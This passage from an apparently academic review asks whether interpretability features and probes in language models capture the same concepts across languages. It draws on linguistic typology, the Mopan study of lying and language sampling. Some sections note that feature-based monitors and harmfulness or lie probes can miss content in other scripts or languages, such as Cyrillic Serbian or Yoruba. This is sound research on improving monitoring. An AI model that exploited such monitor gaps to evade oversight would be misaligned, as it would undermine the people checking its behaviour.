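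Labels can hide these gaps. On Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, language models write the labels. Karne chose features that had labels about content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then tested them on Serbian, which uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters. In a late layer of Gemma-3-27B, the features were inactive on 7.3 per cent of reworded English sentences but 30.1 per cent of Serbian ones. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

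The choice of features favoured English and Russian, so the gap between English and Serbian may be overstated. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, where the features missed 25.6 per cent of sentences in Latin letters and 34.6 per cent of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The model may still have represented the content of the missed sentences through a different feature, but a monitor that relied only on the labelled feature would not have detected it.

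### Checking that the model understands

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a concept is divided because a probe or feature fails in another language. Rahbar trained probes in 17 languages to tell sentences with correct subject-verb agreement from sentences with errors, then tested each probe on the other languages. Probes transferred less well between languages whose grammars differed more (correlation −0.66). This may not mean that distant languages share less, because the probes trained in Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than guessing even in their own language, so they had nothing to transfer.

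The correlation weakened to −0.47 without the four languages. These languages are also among the most distant of the 17, so removing them narrows the range of distances, which can by itself weaken a correlation. Rahbar concludes that the data can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of bad probes. Control tasks don't solve this problem, because a probe may avoid memorising in every language and still be much more accurate in some than in others.

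A bad probe doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails to understand the language, so researchers need to check both. Suppose an English harmfulness probe fails in Yoruba. What this means depends on whether the model understands the Yoruba requests and whether a probe trained on Yoruba can read harmfulness there:

| Does the model understand the requests? | Does a Yoruba probe work? | What the English probe's failure suggests |
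|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model may represent harmfulness differently in the two languages |
| Yes | No | The probe may be missing something that the model uses |
| No | Yes | The activations contain a clue to harmfulness, but perhaps only in particular words |
| No | No | Nothing about whether the languages share the concept |

The engineers could test understanding by asking the model to translate the requests into English or answer questions about what the user wants. Refusal would be a poor test, because a model can understand a harmful request and still comply with it.

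Several of the intervention studies check that the model handles a sentence correctly before including it. In the negation study, a sentence counted only if the model had translated its negation correctly before the researchers changed anything. Boguraev and colleagues trained their vectors only on sentences that the model handled correctly, and Brinkmann and colleagues limited their translation experiment to sentences where Llama-3-8B got the grammar right.

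Testing a feature only on sentences the model understands can make sharing look more common than it is. The Yoruba sentences that a model understands may be the ones with the most English loanwords or the simplest grammar. Researchers should therefore report how many sentences they dropped in each language. They should also choose the test of understanding before they look at the feature. Otherwise they can explain away any failure by deciding that the model didn't understand the sentence, much as Hockett warned that linguists could save a universal by refusing to call the exception a language.

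## Whether the concept is the same one in each language

Before researchers can test a feature for the plural in English and Turkish, they must decide which Turkish words count as plural. They must make a similar decision for every concept in every language they test. Linguists disagree about whether these decisions reflect facts about the languages or are only a convenience for comparing them.

### The dative in Russian and Finnish

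"I gave the book to my brother" can be "ja dal knigu bratu" in Russian and "annoin kirjan veljelle" in Finnish. The languages belong to different families, but in both sentences an ending on the word for "brother" (*-u* and *-lle*) shows that he is the recipient. Grammars call the Russian form the Dative and the Finnish form the Allative. Each has uses that the other lacks. In Russian, "my brother is five" is "bratu pjat' let", roughly "to brother five years". Finnish speakers put *-lle* on the word for "table" to say that something is moving onto it.

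| Use | Russian Dative | Finnish Allative |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient of a book | Yes | Yes |
| The person whose age the speaker gives | Yes | No |
| The surface that something moves onto | No | Yes |

Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, argues that every language has its own grammatical categories and that linguists can't equate them. He proposes comparing languages using definitions made for that purpose, which he calls comparative concepts. He defines a dative, for example, as a marker that is used, among other things, for the recipient with verbs like "give" and "sell", as long as the thing given is marked differently. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative both match. The Dative-Accusative in Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East, doesn't match, because it marks a person who is made to do something, not a recipient.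 Once linguists settle on a definition, they can test a proposed universal, such as the claim that a language's dative marker is always at least as long as its accusative marker.

Haspelmath describes comparative concepts as tools that can be more or less useful but not right or wrong, and says speakers don't have them in their heads. His main argument is that linguists recognise a category by different signs in different languages, and tend to choose the signs that give the answer they want. Linguists still disagree, for example, about whether the Thai word *dii* ("good") is a verb or an adjective.

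Haspelmath is arguing against linguists such as Frederick Newmeyer, who think each language selects its categories from a common stock. On that view, the Korean and Icelandic datives are two instances of one category. Reiner, in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, argues that comparative concepts are just categories that apply across languages. Lander and Arkadiev (2016) argue that comparative concepts need not be independent of the categories of particular languages. Haspelmath denies that the Russian Dative is an instance of "dative" because it has many properties that aren't in the definition. This is not a strong reason, since instances usually have properties that aren't in the definition. A poodle, for example, is a dog even though it has many properties that aren't in the definition of "dog".

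The dispute is hard to settle for human speakers because, as Haspelmath points out, even linguists who believe in inborn categories have no direct access to anyone's mental grammar. Researchers can look inside a language model, however, and test it on the sentences in the table. A feature for recipients should be active on "brother" in both sentences about the book, but not in the Russian sentence about his age or the Finnish one about the table. A feature active in all four sentences would group the two endings together even where their meanings differ, which would be closer to Newmeyer's picture. Testing only sentences about giving wouldn't distinguish these possibilities.

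A multilingual model may find comparative concepts useful even if a speaker of one language does not. For example, a feature for recipients would help a model choose the right case ending when translating between Russian and Finnish. So we have no reason to think a multilingual model lacks a concept just because linguists invented it to compare languages.

### Labels from a single scheme

Brinkmann and colleagues took their labels from Universal Dependencies. Annotators following its common guidelines mark the Russian ending for recipients "Case=Dat" (dative) and the Finnish one "Case=All" (allative). Researchers who searched for a shared dative under "Case=Dat" would find no Finnish examples, and could miss a feature that the model uses for recipients in both languages.

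Shared labels could make grammatical gender look more alike across languages than it is. Feminine nouns are labeled "Gender=Fem" in both French and German, but "table" is feminine in French and masculine in German, and the reverse is true of "bridge". Grammarians call both classes feminine mainly because each contains most of the nouns for women. A probe trained on both languages might score well just by learning which nouns the annotators labeled feminine in each language.

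Researchers could check this by exchanging the labels "Fem" and "Masc" in the German data only, leaving out neuter nouns, and training a linear probe again. Suppose the model uses one direction $u$ for gender in both languages, so that a noun's activation is

$$x=g\,u+m_L$$

where $g$ is 1 for a feminine noun and −1 for a masculine one, and $m_L$ marks the language. The probe's score, before the squeezing, is then

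$$w\cdot x+c=g\,(w\cdot u)+w\cdot m_L+c$$

After the exchange, the probe should score feminine nouns above masculine ones in French and below them in German. But if the model uses one direction $u$ for both languages, the difference between feminine and masculine scores is $2\,w\cdot u$ in each, so no $w$ can do both and accuracy has to fall. If the model instead has two unrelated directions, $u_{fr}$ and $u_{de}$, the probe can set $w=u_{fr}-u_{de}$ and do as well as before. A large fall would be evidence that the model groups the two classes as the annotators do. The researchers should use nouns for objects, because a feature for female people could produce the same fall.

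The choice of scheme matters most where annotators had to pick between defensible answers, as with Thai *dii*, and least where any speaker can check the answer, such as whether a sentence mentions one dog or several.

An intervention avoids much of the problem. If raising one feature makes a model write "la" instead of "le" in French and "die" instead of "der" in German, the annotators' guidelines can't be the cause, because they play no part in what the model writes. Brinkmann and colleagues' altered translations are evidence of this kind. But researchers still have to judge the results, and if they use software trained on the same labels, their judgments will depend on the guidelines again. And if all the sentences are about women, even a successful intervention can't show whether the feature represents grammatical gender or being female.

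### Text translated from English

Parallel texts are also similar by design, because translators try to preserve the meaning of the original. A text translated from English therefore mostly expresses what the English did. Turkish speakers, for example, can say "Ali geldi" ("Ali came") or "Ali gelmiş", which adds that the speaker only heard about it or inferred it. An English sentence rarely contains this information, so a translator usually has no reason to choose "gelmiş". If the model has a feature for hearsay, sentences translated from English may seldom activate it.

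This can raise the overlap score. Imagine that an English news report activates 40 features. A report of the same event by a Turkish journalist activates 50, of which 30 are the same, and 12 of the others represent hearsay and similar meanings that the English leaves out. The overlap score is

$$\frac{30}{40+50-30}=0.5$$

If the researchers use a Turkish translation of the English report instead, the 12 features disappear and the score becomes

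$$\frac{30}{40+38-30}\approx0.63$$

although nothing about the model has changed. In the study by Lindsey and colleagues, Claude itself translated the paragraphs, so the French and Chinese versions may also have lacked distinctions that Claude tends to miss.

Researchers can measure the effect of starting with English by also collecting texts originally written in Turkish and translating them into English. If the overlap is lower for texts that began in Turkish, some of the apparent sharing came from starting with English. Safety researchers face a similar choice between translating harmful prompts literally and adapting them to local circumstances.

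### How closely word meanings match

Even a good translation may replace a word with one that people use rather differently. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured this for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from ten families. They used word vectors. A program computes each word's vector from the words that tend to occur near it, so words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Most of the text came from each language's Wikipedia.

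For the English "beautiful", some of the closest neighbours were "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. The French equivalents were much further from "beau", at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. If the two words belonged to the same network of meanings, neighbours that are close in one language should be close in the other. The researchers therefore defined the alignment of a meaning $c$ in languages $i$ and $j$ as

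$$a=\tfrac12\Big[r_{N_i}\big(s_i(c,n),s_j(c,n)\big)+r_{N_j}\big(s_i(c,n),s_j(c,n)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_i(c,n)$ is the similarity between the words for $c$ and $n$ in language $i$, and $r_{N_i}$ is the correlation over the 100 meanings closest to $c$ in that language.

Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "water" 0.28, "move" 0.14, and "branch" and "feather" 0.12 each. Even two sets of English vectors computed from different collections of text had an average alignment of only 0.53, so the score for "dog" is quite high, though the score for "feather" is still low.

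Thompson and colleagues argue that the differences aren't just noise, because languages aligned better when their speakers had more similar cultures, lived closer together or shared more linguistic history. Together these factors accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation between pairs of languages. But similar cultures may also write about similar topics, which could make a word's contexts more alike without making its meanings any closer. The scores are also a better guide to whole domains, such as animals, than to single words. Their correlation with people's ratings of how closely 201 Dutch and English words matched was only 0.33, but it rose to 0.60 for domain averages.

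Researchers also disagree about which meanings vary most. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between alignment and how concrete a word is, but Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, report that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. They used Wikipedia in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages.

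The high scores for numbers and kinship are good evidence for the view that languages share concepts, but they don't show that the concepts are inborn. Thompson and colleagues point out that counting in tens is a cultural invention, but once two languages have adopted it, "five" and "ten" stand in the same relation in both. Close relatives differ along only a few dimensions, such as sex and generation. Even so, kinship terms aligned more closely between more similar cultures.

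Language models learn from the same kind of text, so we should expect them to share features for "five" or "daughter" more readily than for "branch". A study that tested only numbers would probably overestimate how much a model shares across languages in general. These results are about words like "five", so we can't infer from them whether grammatical categories such as the plural match equally well.

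### Emotion words

*Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) covered far more languages, 2,474 from 20 families, but only 24 emotion concepts. The researchers looked for words that cover two concepts. In Persian, *ænduh* means both grief and regret, while in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, *dard* means both grief and anxiety. They took this as a sign that Persian speakers see grief as closer to regret, while Dargwa speakers see it as closer to anxiety.

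For each language family, the researchers built a network linking concepts expressed by the same word, divided it into clusters and compared the clusters with those of other families. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of families averaged 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. Among the pairs that were more alike than chance would explain, the averages were 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours. "Anxiety" was close to "fear" in the Tai-Kadai languages of Asia, but closer to "grief" and "regret" in the Austroasiatic languages, which include Vietnamese.

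In 13 of the 19 language families that the researchers could analyse this way, pleasantness best predicted which emotions clustered together. In the other six, the best predictor was how physically aroused the emotions make people. The model might therefore represent pleasantness in the same way for many languages while representing anxiety differently in each. The researchers took their ratings of pleasantness and arousal from one group of 200 people online, so their analysis depends on "anxiety" being about equally unpleasant everywhere.

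A shared word is an imperfect sign that two meanings are similar, because a language may rarely use the word in one of those senses. Thompson and colleagues' own scores explained 6.5 times as much of the variation in the Dutch and English ratings as a comparison of which meanings share a word in each language did. The low agreement on emotions therefore doesn't measure how differently people understand them, although the comparison with colours suggests that the method can detect agreement where it exists.

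### Lies and honest mistakes

Companies want to detect when a model is lying, so it matters whether "lying" is the same concept in every language. Danziger studied this with speakers of Mopan, a Mayan language of Belize, in *On trying and lying* (2010). Speranza's *Danziger on Grice* (2011) reproduces most of the article, including the story Danziger used.

A man wants to get drunk in the village but tells his wife that he is going to see his younger brother. When the wife's mother asks where he is, the wife repeats what he told her, which she believes. On the road, the man happens to meet his brother, so his words come true. Danziger asked 13 Americans whether each statement was a lie, and 15 Mopan speakers whether it was *tus*, the word that usually translates "lie":

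| Statement | Americans who called it a lie | Mopan speakers who called it *tus* |
|---|---|---|
| The husband's, as he leaves | 13 of 13 | 15 of 15 |
| The wife's, to her mother | 0 of 13 | 13 of 15 |
| The husband's, after he meets his brother | 13 of 13 | 2 of 15 |

The Americans judged by what the speaker believed, and most of the Mopan speakers judged by whether the words were true. The two who still called the husband's statement *tus* at the end argued that it was still false because he had met his brother by accident and hadn't *gone* to see him. Danziger concludes that the philosopher Paul Grice's rule for conversation, "Try to make your contribution one that is true", is not universal as he worded it, because trying to say something true isn't enough for Mopan speakers.

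The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. It's less clear that language caused it. The Americans were middle-class and college-educated, and wrote their answers in a group. The Mopan speakers came from farming communities where few people go beyond primary school, and they answered aloud, one at a time. Danziger chose very different groups on purpose and thinks Americans with less schooling might have answered more like the Mopan speakers.

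Another possibility is that *tus* just means "falsehood". Danziger anticipated this and asked nine of the Mopan speakers whether *tus* is good, bad or in between. Eight said it was bad, while five of the 13 Americans said the same of lying. This shows that the Mopan speakers disapprove of *tus*, but people can disapprove of falsehood too. Mopan also has ordinary words for "want", "believe" and "know", so its speakers can describe a deliberate attempt to deceive even if *tus* doesn't specifically mean that. *Are false implicatures lies?* (Weissman and Terkourafi, 2018) cites the study as an example of how hard it is to identify a concept through the nearest word in each language.

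Other studies have also found variation, but not always of the same kind. Adha's doctoral thesis reports that Indonesian and Chinese participants gave most weight to whether a statement was false, while Hungarians and Russians gave most weight to whether the speaker believed it was. *Lying about the future* (Erut, Smith and Barrett, 2023) compared Shuar-Achuar communities in Ecuador with people in 12 other countries. The Shuar-Achuar can consider a confident prediction a lie if it turns out wrong, but they don't consider a promise a lie if circumstances prevent someone from keeping it.

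In favor of universality, all 28 people in Danziger's study agreed about the husband's deliberate falsehood. Erut (2021), in *Lying*, also found that people in a wide range of communities consider intentions when judging whether someone is lying. But he notes that Japanese and Korean have no simple way to distinguish lying from unknowingly saying something false.

### Describing cases instead of translating words

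Suppose a probe perfectly detects whether a speaker believes what they are saying. Its output would match the Americans' judgments in all three cases, but would match those of most of the Mopan speakers only for the husband's statement as he leaves. Engineers who tested it in Mopan using examples labelled *tus* and "not *tus*" would conclude that it had failed, even if the model represented belief in the same way in both languages.

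For a company that wants to know whether a model is being dishonest, the speaker's belief is probably what matters. Its engineers could define their target as "a statement the speaker believes to be false, made in order to deceive" and ask Mopan speakers to judge examples against it. This definition is a comparative concept in Haspelmath's sense because it doesn't depend on the boundaries of either "lie" or *tus*. If the probe worked in both languages, the engineers could claim that it detects deliberate deception in both, but not that the model has a universal concept of lying.

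A study needs to state who defined the concept and which languages they had in mind. If it uses borrowed labels, it also needs to state whose guidelines the annotators followed and how they handled doubtful cases.

It should also state whether native speakers supplied original examples or only translated and judged existing ones. Danziger adapted her story from one that other researchers wrote for Americans, and she admits that the wife's answer is unusual in Mopan, because a speaker would normally add a marker to show that she was repeating someone else's words. Several respondents also interrupted the story to ask which man it was about. According to Danziger, Mopan storytelling has no genre of fiction. Mopan speakers may therefore find it strange to be asked about invented examples, which are the usual material for testing a language model.

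## Which languages are tested and whether they count as separate evidence

French and Italian both divide nouns into masculine and feminine, and they inherited this division from Latin. Finding it in Italian therefore adds little to finding it in French. Likewise, if a language model uses a feature for gender in French, finding that it uses the same feature in Italian adds little evidence that the concept is universal. When researchers report that a model shares a concept across 23 languages, readers need to know whether those languages provide 23 separate pieces of evidence or closer to four.

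### Descent, contact and missing grammars

Suppose 50 languages descend from an ancestor that put the verb last and had postpositions, and another 50 from one that put the verb before the object and had prepositions. None has changed since. Word order perfectly predicts which of the 100 languages have postpositions, but there are only two independent cases, one for each ancestor. If each ancestor had acquired postpositions or prepositions by the toss of a coin, a perfect match in the predicted direction would happen one time in four.

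Languages also influence their neighbours, even unrelated ones, because many people speak more than one language and carry words and constructions between them. *Large and ancient linguistic areas* (Bickel, 2015) cites an estimate that half of all languages have another language within 30 kilometres. It adds that some features seem to form patterns across whole continents, so even languages thousands of kilometres apart may not be independent.

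Linguists can study only the languages that somebody has described. Jan Rijkhoff and Dik Bakker called the resulting skew "bibliographic bias". Researchers who study language models face a stronger bias, because they also need digital text, labelled examples and a model that works well in the language.

### How typologists choose languages

*A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms from the typologist Alan Bell. The universe is everything a claim is about, the frame is the list of languages researchers could study, and the sample is what they draw from the frame. For the company with the harmfulness probe, the universe might be every language its users write in, and the frame might be the languages for which it has labelled requests. If the company has no labelled requests in Yoruba, no selection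 method can put Yoruba in the sample.

Rijkhoff and Bakker distinguished several ways of drawing a language sample. A random sample ignores how languages are related, so most of it may come from a few large families. A probability sample aims for languages that are as independent as possible, which limits its size, because once every family is included, any language added is related to one already there. A variety sample aims to include as many kinds of language as possible, especially unusual ones. Probability samples suit claims about how common a pattern is, while variety samples are better for finding exceptions to an absolute universal. Many studies instead use whatever languages are easiest to get, which typologists call convenience sampling.

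Matthew Dryer developed one of the best-known ways of dealing with related languages. He illustrates it in *Problems testing typological correlations with the online WALS* with two kinds of consonant, uvular ones (made at the very back of the mouth, like the French "r") and glottalized ones (which involve closing the vocal cords). Uvular consonants occur in 47 of the 99 languages with glottalized consonants (47 per cent), but in only 51 of the 467 languages without them (11 per cent). Many of these languages are relatives or neighbours, so the difference is less impressive than it looks.

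Dryer therefore counts genera instead of languages. A genus is a group of clearly related languages, such as Germanic or Romance, and the genera in the *World Atlas of Language Structures* (WALS) are meant to be of comparable age throughout the world. Dryer puts that age at 3,500 to 4,000 years. He divides the world into six continental areas and counts the genera in each area that contain at least one language of a given type, so a genus with 40 languages of the same type counts once. He then checks whether the pattern holds in every area. If the areas were independent and the pattern were equally likely to go either way in each, all six would match a prediction by chance one time in 64.

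The method discards differences between languages of the same genus and type, and it treats Germanic and Slavic as separate although both are Indo-European. Newer statistical methods keep all the languages and estimate how much of their resemblance comes from shared ancestry. Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic Typology*, do this on a continuous scale, so that close relatives add less new information than distant ones. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker (2021), in *Statistical bias control in typology*, include terms for descent and geography. They tested whether languages that put the verb before the object differ from others in their use of prefixes and suffixes, and found that word order had no effect when both terms were in the model.

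### A test of 191 universals

Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues applied such methods on a much larger scale in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (2025). They started from more than 2,000 claims in the online Universals Archive and kept 146 if-then claims that they could check against Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features in 2,430 languages. They broke those claims down into 191 simple universals. Half of the tests used at least 1,679 languages.

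For Greenberg's universal 4, which links subject-object-verb order to postpositions, the analysis has roughly this form:

$$\log\frac{P(V_i=1)}{1-P(V_i=1)}=\alpha+\beta A_i+d_i+g_i+r_i$$

Here $V_i$ is 1 if language $i$ has subject-object-verb order, and $A_i$ is 1 if it has postpositions. The term $d_i$ takes similar values for languages with a recent common ancestor, $g_i$ takes similar values for languages spoken near each other, and $r_i$ is the same for all languages in the same large region. The researchers counted a universal as supported if they could be 95 per cent confident that $\beta$ wasn't zero.

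Of the 191 universals, 174 had support when the analysis left out the terms for descent and geography, but only 89 did when it included them. Both analyses used the same languages, so having well over a thousand of them did not prevent family resemblance from being mistaken for a universal.

The 89 survivors then went through an evolutionary test. The researchers placed the languages on a family tree covering the whole world and asked whether the two features had changed together. Under one model, a language is equally likely to gain postpositions whatever its word order. Under the other, the rate depends on word order. For 60 universals, the second model was clearly better. The results varied a lot by type:

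| Type of universal | Example of the type | Supported by both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | If a language has a dual, it has a plural | 24 of 30 |
| Narrow word order | If the order is subject-object-verb, there are postpositions | 24 of 65 |
| Broad word order | If adjectives take the form of relative clauses, subject-verb-object order is more likely | 8 of 72 |
| Other | If possessed nouns agree with their possessors, verbs agree with their subjects | 4 of 24 |

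Universal 4 was among the best supported. The example about adjectives failed, as did most universals that link word order to another part of grammar. Verkerk and colleagues report that general claims also did badly, such as Greenberg's proposal that languages with only suffixes have postpositions and those with only prefixes have prepositions.

The result depends somewhat on how the researchers represented descent. When they replaced the detailed family tree with a simple label for each language's family, 67 of the 89 universals remained supported. The estimated strengths were still very similar between the two analyses (correlation 0.93), so the universals that lost support were probably near the threshold.

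They also checked whether universals failed more often if the linguists who proposed them had used small or geographically skewed samples, and found that they didn't. Greenberg's 30 languages were enough to suggest patterns that hold up in a sample many times larger. This is encouraging for interpretability researchers who can study only a few languages, but it applies to finding hypotheses and not to confirming them, since more than two thirds of the 191 universals failed at least one of the tests.

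These results partly contradict a well-known 2011 paper by Michael Dunn, Simon Greenhill, Stephen Levinson and Russell Gray. Dunn and his co-authors studied how word order had changed within four large language families and concluded that the connections between word-order features were mostly peculiar to each family. On their view, a correlation across the world's languages may be a by-product of how a few families happened to develop. Greenhill and Gray also co-wrote the 2025 study, which found the same combinations of features evolving repeatedly in different families and regions.

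The larger study is better evidence that some universals are real. If the languages of one family have seldom changed their word order, that family contains few events from which to detect a connection, so a negative result there is weak evidence that no connection exists. Pooling all families provides more events but estimates an average, and the connection could still be strong in one family and absent in another. Verkerk and colleagues accept that universals may differ in strength between lineages. Interpretability studies that report only an average over languages can hide the same kind of variation. A probe that does well on average could still fail throughout one family, or work in English but fail in Tajik, which is also Indo-European.

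### What researchers call "typologically diverse"

*What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) found 110 language technology papers that claim to have tested "typologically diverse" languages. The median paper tested 11 languages. English appeared in 63 papers, German in 60, Russian in 58 and Finnish in 57, while no language from the Americas appeared in more than 10. Many papers gave no reason for calling their languages diverse, and four didn't name the languages at all.

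Ploeger and colleagues compared the samples by measuring the average distance between the languages in each one, using databases of grammatical features. On this scale, Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. The least diverse sample consisted of English, French and Spanish. The most diverse also had only three languages: North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh. Ploeger and colleagues also showed that a skewed selection can make a multilingual system look better than it is.

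Taking one language from each family, a common remedy, doesn't guarantee diversity. Ploeger and colleagues found that for 32 per cent of the languages in Grambank, the grammatically closest language belonged to another family. They recommend choosing languages directly by their grammatical features. Typologists usually avoid this because they would be selecting for the features they want to study. Researchers who measure how well a model performs don't have that problem, since grammar isn't the outcome they measure.

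Later reviews suggest the skew persists. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 studies of what language models know about syntax, and 69 per cent of them tested only English. In the studies that reported accuracy, it rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of digital support for languages. Conclusions drawn from well-supported languages therefore probably overstate how well models handle the rest.

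Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. Of these languages, 83 were Indo-European and none belonged to the Oceanic branch of Austronesian, which includes Māori, Samoan and Fijian. Languages with the most resources typically had tests for 14 kinds of task, while low-resource languages had tests for one to three. Safety was especially neglected. Counting each language in each dataset separately, the researchers found only about 25 cases in which a dataset tested safety or toxicity, almost all in better-resourced languages, so the company would struggle to find a ready-made test of its probe in Yoruba.

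### How much evidence 23 languages contain

The 23 languages that Brinkmann and colleagues studied are one of the broadest samples in this kind of research. Using the languages that Aya-23-8B supports was a sensible way to study that model, but it makes this a convenience sample:

| Family | Languages | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Italian, Persian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Russian, Spanish, Ukrainian | 15 |
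| Afro-Asiatic | Arabic, Hebrew | 2 |
| Six others, with one language each | Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish, Vietnamese | 6 |

Suppose the researchers measure something in each language, such as how often an intervention works, and take a plain average. Let each result have variance $\sigma^2$, let any two results from the same family have correlation $\rho$, and let results from different families be independent. If family $f$ has $n_f$ languages and there are $n$ in total, the variance of the average is

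$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_f n_f\big[1+(n_f-1)\rho\big]$$

With $m$ independent languages it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent languages that would be just as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_f n_f\big[1+(n_f-1)\rho\big]}$$

For $\rho=0.5$, the 15 Indo-European languages contribute $15\times8=120$ to the sum, the two Afro-Asiatic languages contribute 3, and the remaining six contribute 6 in total. The 23 languages are therefore equivalent to $529/129$, or about 4, independent languages. If languages in the same family always gave identical results ($\rho=1$), the equivalent number would be $529/235$, or about 2. Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to about 12.

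These correlations are assumptions. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for this study, and it may differ between concepts. The calculation also ignores contact between language families, which would reduce the number further.

Much of the loss comes from one family dominating the average. The researchers could instead average the results within each family and then average across the eight families. With $\rho=0.5$, this would provide as much evidence as nearly 9 independent languages, and with $\rho=1$, as much as 8. The new average describes the typical family rather than the typical language, which is usually appropriate for a claim about untested families.

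Dryer's method gives a similar result. The 23 languages belong to 13 genera and come from only three of his six areas, with none native to Australia, New Guinea or the Americas. Arabic and Hebrew are the only languages from his African area, which includes the Semitic languages of the Middle East, so the sample has no language from sub-Saharan Africa. Even a pattern found in all three areas would occur by chance one time in eight.

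The problem is worse for concepts that only some languages have. Brinkmann and colleagues reported a feature that was highly influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The six languages that are the only ones tested from their families all lack gender, so the 15 are all Indo-European or Afro-Asiatic. If 13 are Indo-European and two are Afro-Asiatic, their plain average provides little more evidence than two independent languages would when $\rho=0.5$. The finding could still be true of gender in general, but it is weak evidence about Swahili, whose many noun classes most linguists also regard as a kind of gender.

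Other intervention studies have narrower samples. Twelve of the 15 languages that Boguraev and colleagues studied are Indo-European, including all seven that appear in every experiment. The equivalent figure for their 15 languages is about 3 at $\rho=0.5$.

### What makes languages alike inside a model

A language's family is an imperfect guide to how a model processes it. Andrylie and colleagues found signs of resemblance within families. Among the features their method classed as shared, English had most in common with German, and Russian had a lot in common with Bulgarian. But *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) reports a neuron overlap of 0.64 for Chinese and Japanese, which belong to different families, and 0.41 for Finnish and Hungarian, which are related. Japanese borrowed many of its words and characters from Chinese,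 so a model receives some of the same tokens in both.

Shared tokens can therefore act like contact between neighbours. Researchers often measure how far two languages differ in their tokens with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ give the frequency of each token in the two languages, and $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

$$\tfrac12\sum_t P(t)\log_2\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}+\tfrac12\sum_t Q(t)\log_2\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}$$

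The token divergence between two languages is 0 if they use the same tokens equally often and 1 if they share none. Among the nine languages in *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), it was lowest for similar languages in the same script, such as Portuguese and Spanish, and highest for pairs with different scripts, such as Japanese and Indonesian. A low divergence can therefore reflect a common script, a common ancestor or both.

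Script also affects how many tokens a text needs. Karne found that Gemma-3-27B used about 1.2 tokens per word for English, 2.0 for Serbian in Latin letters and 2.3 for the same Serbian text in Cyrillic. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) tested whether such differences explain why the two versions of a Serbian sentence activate different features, and found almost no correlation (0.055) between the difference in token count and the overlap score. The paper concludes that tokenization isn't the explanation, but the result rules out only the number of tokens. The two versions also consist of different tokens, which could matter even when the counts are equal. Verma and colleagues' experiments with romanised text are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

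Translated text is another source of dependence between languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the language versions in their datasets were translations from English. If a researcher tests a plural feature on 23 translations of one English sentence, an oddity in that sentence affects all 23 results. Translations in the training data can also create dependence by teaching the model to connect particular languages. A test set translated from English may also overlap with English text the model has seen.

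The amount of training text in each language may also matter. In a version of the model BLOOM with about a billion parameters, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found high overlap among the features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Late in training, Arabic shared more features with other languages than Hindi did, even though Hindi, unlike Arabic, is related to those four. The paper suggests this is because Arabic made up 5 per cent of the training data and Hindi 2 per cent.

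That is only one comparison, and the evidence from other models is mixed. When Harrasse and colleagues raised the share of English in the data from 20 to 90 per cent, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from about 77 to 84 per cent. In the 90 per cent version, Chinese and Arabic overlapped more than French and German did (87 against 78 per cent), even though all four had equal shares of the data. Differences in data, descent or script can't explain this. Boguraev and colleagues found little connection between data and transfer for two of their three grammatical patterns, and a stronger one for gender. They could check this in only one model, with between 7 and 13 languages.

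### A regression for studies of shared features

Researchers can borrow the typologists' approach and include these influences in a regression. Suppose they have found a plural feature in English and tested it on sentences in many other languages. Let $p_{js}$ be the probability that it responds as its label predicts to sentence $s$ in language $j$. One possible model is

$$\log\frac{p_{js}}{1-p_{js}}=\beta_0+\beta_1S_j+\beta_2T_j+\beta_3R_{js}+\beta_4\log D_j+f_{j}+g_j+l_j+t_s$$

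Here $S_j$ is 1 if the language uses a different script from English, $T_j$ is the divergence between its tokens and those of English, $R_{js}$ is 1 if the sentence is a translation from English, and $D_j$ is the amount of training text in the language. The remaining terms are random effects, which capture differences that the other variables don't explain. The term $f_j$ is the same for all languages in a family, $g_j$ is similar for languages spoken near each other, $l_j$ is specific to each language, and $t_s$ is the same for every translation of one sentence.

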